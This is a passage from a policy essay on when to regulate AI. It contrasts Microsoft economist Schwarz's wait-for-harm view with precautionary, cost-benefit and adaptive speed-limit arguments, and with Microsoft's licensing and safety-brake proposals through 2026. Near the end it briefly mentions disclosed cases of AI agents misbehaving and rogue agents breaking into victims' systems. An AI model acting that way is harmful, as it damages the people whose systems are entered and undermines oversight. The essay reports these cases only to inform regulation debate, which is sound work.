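In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI now because AI could cause human extinction. They admit that most experts who warn of extinction do not think it likely, and that there is no scientific consensus on the probability. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. Their legal claim is ambitious, since, as they acknowledge,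 lawyers still disagree about what the principle requires. But the practical case against waiting doesn't depend on the legal claim, because no legislature would be left to respond after extinction.

Mowshowitz says he would oppose regulation too if he saw no risk of AI killing everyone or taking control of the future. That risk is probably the main point of disagreement between Schwarz and the people most worried about AI. They could agree with nearly everything Schwarz says about cars and spam and still reject his conclusion, because they expect a different kind of harm.

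Even harm that falls far short of apocalypse can be irreversible. In Mowshowitz's *AI #11*, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish says that models "built out in the open can never be recalled". A company can switch off a chatbot on its own servers if it finds that the chatbot gives dangerous advice, but if it has published the model for anyone to download, a law passed afterwards will not remove the copies on computers all over the world.

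Nobody has found a way to take back a published model. Early regulation might also be hard to reverse, as Ball fears, but legislatures do repeal laws.

An illustration shows how Schwarz's two principles can conflict. Suppose that a rule blocks $1 million of benefit, as in his own example, but removes a 1-in-100 chance of a $1 billion loss. The harm it prevents, on average, is

0.01 × $1,000,000,000 = $10,000,000

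which is ten times the benefit it blocks. This rule passes the cost-benefit test before anyone has lost a cent, but under the wait-for-harm rule lawmakers could not adopt it. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, either. The rule breaks even when the chance of the loss is 1 in 1,000, so a regulator who guessed 1 in 100 could be wrong by a factor of ten without making society worse off.

Defenders of waiting might say that the threat of lawsuits would make companies careful, and that is a good answer for harm that a firm can repair or pay for. Kretschmer and colleagues, who prefer liability to the EU's approach, argue that liability would force firms to know what data went into their systems and how to retrain them after a breach. But the threat is weaker when the harm could exceed what the firm is worth. Suppose the firm in the illustration is worth $50 million and bears the full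 $1 million cost of the precaution. It cannot lose more than it has, so a 1-in-100 chance of ruin costs it only $500,000 on average. If it cares only about money, it will skip the precaution, and if the worst happens, the victims will recover at most a twentieth of their losses. The government could make the firm buy insurance, but that would be ex ante regulation.

The obvious problem with the illustration is that its 1 in 100 figure is made up. In *Rules for Robots*, a paper from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, James Broughel tells policymakers to "avoid Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. However little you believe the stranger, a large enough reward would make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

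The same thing happens if the possible loss in the illustration is $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. The rule then breaks even at a probability of 1 in 100 million. Nobody can tell a 1 in 100 million chance from a 1 in 10 billion chance for an event that has never happened, yet at the lower probability the rule costs a hundred times what it is worth. Opponents of regulation can use the same trick by imagining a tiny chance that a rule will prevent some enormous benefit. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends dismissing low-confidence, long-range forecasts and focusing on the harms people can already observe.

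This is a serious objection to regulating because of a very small probability of a very large loss. It is weaker when the probability is 1 in 100 and some evidence supports it, such as a test in which a model helped with something dangerous. The survey of researchers falls between these cases because it records informed opinion, not how often anything happens. Taking large risks seriously also doesn't require regulating everything. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) discuss some quite drastic controls on the computing power used to build AI, but recommend using them only for risks that justify acting in advance, leaving small-scale computing alone, and reviewing the controls periodically.

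### Models of learning

Schwarz's best argument was that lawmakers learn from experience, and economists have tried to work out what follows from that. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, where people learn about a technology by using it more, from learning by waiting, where they learn as time passes. They class Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) as a model of learning by waiting and Gans (2025) as a model of learning by doing.

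If only use can reveal a technology's harms, delaying the technology also delays the knowledge needed to regulate it, as Schwarz suggested. But if understanding improves with time, perhaps because researchers are studying existing systems, a slower start gives lawmakers more information, although people go without some of the benefits in the meantime.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's own model includes both kinds of learning. A technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. In each period a firm decides how far to scale it up and can never scale it back down. The firm tends to take too much risk, either because it does not bear all of the harm if the technology is bad or because it gets an outsized share of the gains if it is good. The firm also knows at least as much as the regulator does at every stage.

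The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result, and allow the regulator to use taxes as well as limits. They prove that the regulator can do no better than an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose, given what it knows, if it controlled the technology itself, and revises the cap as it learns more.

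The firm is free to stay below the cap, and it may do so to see whether bad news arrives. Because scaling cannot be undone, society does at least as well from that caution as it would if the regulator were in charge. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has finitely many possible levels, the cap is the only policy that offers this guarantee and that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

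The result counts against the wait-for-harm rule, because the cap applies from the first period, before anyone has been hurt. It also bears on the argument that regulators know too little to act early, since the regulator in the model knows less than the firm and still does best by setting a cap. But the theorem doesn't require a low cap. A regulator with good reason to be optimistic might set it so high that the firm never reached it, and the outcome would then be much like the one under Schwarz's rule.

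Defenders of waiting would also dispute some of the model's assumptions. The regulator in the model wants what is best for society, can measure how far the firm has scaled up, and can revise the cap every period. Cochrane would deny the first assumption, and Thierer and Dickinson, who complain that agencies change their rules too slowly, would deny the last.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume irreversibility, which describes a published model fairly well but a chatbot on a company's own servers much less well, at least until other people have built their businesses or habits around it. Trying out a service and fixing what goes wrong is a more reasonable way to learn when the company can withdraw it.

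## The remarks in the 2023 debate and Microsoft's own policy

Schwarz advised governments to wait while officials in Washington and Brussels were preparing to act. On the day he spoke, the New York Times published an essay by Lina Khan headlined "We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How." Khan then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law. Fortune (2023) quoted her as saying that "we already can see several risks", including that AI would strengthen the largest technology companies. Schwarz, by contrast, had told Asher that nobody could predict where the problems would be.

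The two were closer than that on policy. Khan's essay was largely about enforcing existing law, which defenders of waiting also recommend. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Organic Folly*, a critic complained of having missed both the regulatory issue and "the 'here's how' part".

Vice President Harris met the heads of four AI companies the next day, 4 May. The White House (2023) listed Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the participants. According to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*, officials stressed that companies should make sure AI was safe before they released it. Harris (2023), in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, warned that AI could "dramatically increase threats to safety and security". Nadella, Schwarz's chief executive, heard this a day after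 Schwarz had told governments to wait before regulating, though the White House was asking companies to be careful rather than proposing a law.

On 11 May two committees of the European Parliament approved a version of the AI Act, by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions. As Fortune described it later that month, the bill would require companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products run, to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Eight days before the vote, Schwarz had called regulation of training sets "pretty disastrous", though he was talking about Congress and may have had something stricter than a summary in mind.

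Altman testified before a Senate judiciary subcommittee on 16 May, according to Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023). The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and had to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real" (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). His position is nearly the opposite of Schwarz's wait-for-harm rule, but he was not responding to Schwarz.

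Social media is a fair test of Schwarz's theory because Congress waited to regulate it. According to Blumenthal, the harm to children was plain, but senators were still trying to pass a bill about it in 2023. There was a similar delay before Britain introduced its driving test.

### Later use of the remarks

Schwarz seems to have had no influence on any of this. No legislator or advocacy group appears to have cited him in a bill, a hearing or a policy paper. The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, did repost The Sociable's account of the panel. Eight months later, in The Sociable's *Microsoft CEO contradicts his own chief economist* (2024), Hinchliffe quoted Schwarz alongside Nadella's comments at Davos to embarrass Microsoft.

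Senators had a chance to raise Schwarz's remarks on 12 September 2023, when Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee on a proposal to license AI companies. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), the official record of the hearing, Blumenthal opened by saying, "there will be regulation. The only question is, how soon and what?" The senior Republican, Josh Hawley, called the country's experience with social media "nearly an unmitigated disaster". Neither mentioned in his opening statement that Microsoft's chief economist had recommended waiting.

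One likely reason is that by September the quotation, a few sentences from a panel on business opportunities, added little for either side. Smith had spent the summer calling for more regulation, so anyone who wanted Microsoft's view could turn to him. Opponents of early rules could draw on whole studies by Thierer and others.

### What Microsoft proposed

Smith had set out the company's position on 25 May, twenty-two days after the Geneva panel, in a speech and a blog post. Microsoft thought existing law was enough for most uses of AI, but Smith wanted new law for foundation models and a new agency to apply it. Altman had made similar recommendations to the Senate nine days earlier.

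The fullest version is in Smith's written testimony for the September hearing. Smith (2023), in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, backed a framework by Blumenthal and Hawley that would license companies doing high-risk AI development and create an independent body to oversee them. Nearly everything Microsoft supported in May and September would apply before any harm:

| Proposal | What the law would require | When it applies |
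|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced models | A company gets permission from the oversight body | Before harm |
| Safety brakes | Developers build a way to shut down AI that controls systems such as the power grid, and operators test it regularly | Before harm |
| Licensed data centres | AI that controls such systems runs only where the operator has a second way to stop it | Before harm |
| Know your customer | Cloud companies, and sometimes developers, check who is using highly capable models | Before harm |
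| Labelling | Companies mark images, audio and video made with AI, at least where the risk is significant | Before harm |
| Liability | Companies answer in court when AI violates privacy or civil rights | After harm |

The customer checks are the most relevant to what Schwarz said. Smith took the idea from banking, where such checks make money laundering harder, and wanted AI companies to avoid unwittingly serving "bad actors". Schwarz had used the same phrase for the same people, but he wanted lawmakers to wait for harm before regulating, while Smith wanted a law that would keep some bad actors from getting access at all.

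Smith also addressed the argument for waiting, without naming Schwarz. He conceded that few AI systems yet controlled anything critical enough to need a safety brake, but wrote that "we shouldn't use that as an excuse for delay". He wanted to start writing rules "for the future that we know is coming". That sentence is hard to reconcile with Schwarz's view that nobody can say where the problems will be.

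Smith's historical examples support him less well than he seems to have thought. In his main example, the lift, people feared that the cable would break, Elisha Otis invented a brake that would catch the falling car, and cities soon made such brakes compulsory. He also mentions the collision avoidance systems that governments require in aeroplanes. Congress followed the order Schwarz recommended, making those systems compulsory in 1987, the year after two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, and 82 people died. The lift example is weak for a different reason, because Otis had a working brake before any city required one. Smith wanted AI systems to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" as well as shut down, and it is doubtful that anybody in 2023 knew how to make them do the first reliably.

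Elsewhere, Smith was nearly as cautious as Schwarz. He suggested that Congress begin with only those federal contractors that supply AI for important decisions about people, and require them to attest that they followed the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk. "It's always better to learn to walk before trying to run," he wrote. In June he told Pitchers, in *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*, that he expected a voluntary international code to become mandatory, but that "it's good to get it right" first. A voluntary code would partly solve the problem in Schwarz's licence analogy, that early lawmakers don't know what to test for. They could find out by watching companies try the code, without waiting for people to be harmed.

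### One company and two positions

There are at least three ways to explain the gap between Schwarz and Smith:

- Schwarz was giving a personal opinion.
- They agreed on the main points and stressed different parts.
- Microsoft benefited from saying both things and was content to do so.

Schwarz's remarks were most likely his personal opinion. AI policy is not among the duties Microsoft lists for him, and he argued "as an economist". In *Monday Evening Keynote*, a speech at an Atlanta Federal Reserve conference, Schwarz (2025) described his team's work on AI as measuring its effect on productivity. The statement Microsoft gave Fortune in May 2023 neither backed nor disowned him, which is roughly what one would expect from a press office when an executive speaks outside his area.

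The second explanation is partly right. Both men said that AI needed regulation, and both worried about losing its benefits. One could also read Schwarz as talking about today's ordinary applications and Smith about the most powerful future models. But Schwarz was on a panel about generative AI, which runs on the foundation models Smith singled out, and he made no exception for the powerful ones. The two men disagreed about when to regulate, which was Schwarz's main point.

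Nothing in the public record shows that Microsoft planned, as a cynic might suspect, to delay regulation while it was selling its first generative AI products and to support licences later, once it was ahead. A company that wanted to slow down legislators would also have had better means than remarks by a pricing expert at a conference in Geneva. Still, the charge that licensing protects established companies has some merit, whether or not anyone planned it.

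Open-source developers would have the most trouble. Anyone can download their models, so they can't check who their customers are, and Fortune noted in its report on the May proposals that they would be unlikely to meet Microsoft's conditions. A start-up called Together was planning to train models on a network of spare computers, including people's laptops, which would have bypassed the licensed data centres. Microsoft had a second interest in the proposals. Smith wanted developers of highly capable models to run them only on licensed cloud services, and Microsoft owns Azure, one of the largest. It would have been selling other companies the means of complying with a law it had helped to design. Khan's fear that AI would mostly benefit a handful of powerful companies applies to that arrangement as much as to an unregulated market.

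There is some evidence on the other side. Google is as much an incumbent as Microsoft, yet in a policy paper the same week it did not ask for a new agency and preferred that existing regulators update their rules. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, who testified beside Smith in September, dismissed uncontrollable AI as "science fiction" but accepted that high-risk services might need licences. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry, so it had little to gain from less competition among its customers. Open models would fail the customer checks because nobody controls who uses them, but that is the risk the checks are meant to reduce, so Microsoft could have been right even if it was self-interested.

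Altman's behaviour in those weeks suggests a narrower suspicion, that companies asking for ex ante regulation usually want a particular version of it. He said OpenAI did not want regulatory capture, but the day before Smith's speech he told reporters in London that the company would leave the European market if it could not comply with the AI Act.

### Microsoft in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon were lobbying the US Senate for a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI. The ban was part of President Trump's budget bill. At about the same time Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, told a meeting of AI researchers that regulation "can speed us up done properly". He was already worried about AI-generated misinformation and misuse in biology.

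The contrast was real but smaller than it first looked. In its original headline, the Guardian reported that Horvitz had said Trump's planned ban would "hold us back". He had actually been describing people who claim that regulation holds the field back. The paper corrected the article on 24 June, retitling it *Regulation ‘done properly’ can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist*, and added a statement from Fred Humphries, who runs Microsoft's US government affairs. Humphries said the company supported "federal preemption on frontier models", meaning a national law that overrides state laws on the most advanced systems, while leaving states their traditional areas of authority.

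Humphries' position is consistent with Smith's in 2023, since someone can want strong national rules and no state rules. But the ban itself doesn't follow from Smith's position, because it came with no national rules to replace the state rules it blocked. It doesn't follow from Schwarz's argument either. He wanted lawmakers to act once they had seen real harm, and the ban would have stopped states from passing AI rules for ten years, however much harm they saw. The Senate removed the ban from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

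A year later the US government was restricting AI models without a law designed for the purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a cybersecurity risk. Officials then pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On 9 July, after both restrictions had eased, Nolan (2026) published an interview with Smith, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*. Smith said the government had been right to act and that someone needs to assess the most advanced models before release, but he objected to "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He said officials had found an urgent risk and their only tool was export controls.

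This episode is a problem for the wait-for-harm rule. Schwarz assumed that if lawmakers held off, AI would stay unregulated until they could learn from actual harm what to do. Congress held off, but officials who saw a danger acted before any harm occurred, using a law written for another purpose and publishing no criteria. Schwarz thought early rules would be bad because lawmakers would know too little, but the officials who improvised in June 2026 knew no more and had much less time. Smith had commercial reasons to object, as he more or less admitted when he said foreign customers won't buy American services unless they are sure of "continuity of supply".

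By October Smith was asking for urgent global rules. He called for independent evaluators to vet new developments and for an "emergency brake" in a BBC interview, which Reuters summarized in a piece The Jerusalem Post published as *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*. He also wanted the law to require companies to write incident reports, and to require that victims be told when a rogue AI agent breaks into their systems. *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* (Leong, 2026) attributed the call for an emergency brake to Nadella as well.

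Smith said that AI, unlike every carton of milk in the shops, is not subject to safety rules and inspection. The comparison is little help in deciding when regulation should begin. In the 1850s, New York dairies sold filthy milk from cows fed on distillery waste, and by contemporary estimates it killed thousands of infants a year before the state outlawed it. Schwarz could cite milk as a case where rules followed harm, though most people would probably say these rules came much too late.

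Schwarz and Smith may also have been closer by then than in 2023, because Anthropic and OpenAI had begun disclosing cases of AI agents misbehaving. Smith's demand that companies notify victims implies that there are some. If a break-in by a rogue agent counts as real harm, Schwarz's first condition was met, and he would next have to apply his cost-benefit test. Requiring incident reports might well pass, since they cost little. Vetting every advanced model before release would cost more, and whether it passed would depend on how much damage one expected from the models it would block.

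### What Schwarz has said since

Schwarz does not appear to have publicly repeated or withdrawn his advice about regulation. His 2025 speech in Atlanta was about productivity and financial markets, and AI regulation did not come up. When the moderator asked about the risks of AI agents, he gave advice for the people who use them. He said that if there is "any meaningful risk at all", you need to be "double sure, and triple sure", and that AI should take over a task only when we are certain it can do the task better and more safely than a better-than-average human.

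That standard is demanding and applies before anything goes wrong. He was advising businesses, not legislators, so he wasn't taking back what he said in Geneva, but he was more interested in prevention than he had been two years earlier. He brought up the fatal Uber crash and blamed a system that gave the self-driving car's backup driver no incentive to pay attention.

As a remedy, Schwarz recommended testing people who monitor AI much as the US Transportation Security Administration tests airport screeners. Screeners can work for forty years without seeing a bomb, so the agency sends its own people through checkpoints with one to see whether the screeners notice. Such drills reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. Regulators could learn from tests of AI models in much the same way, though Schwarz did not extend the idea to regulators.
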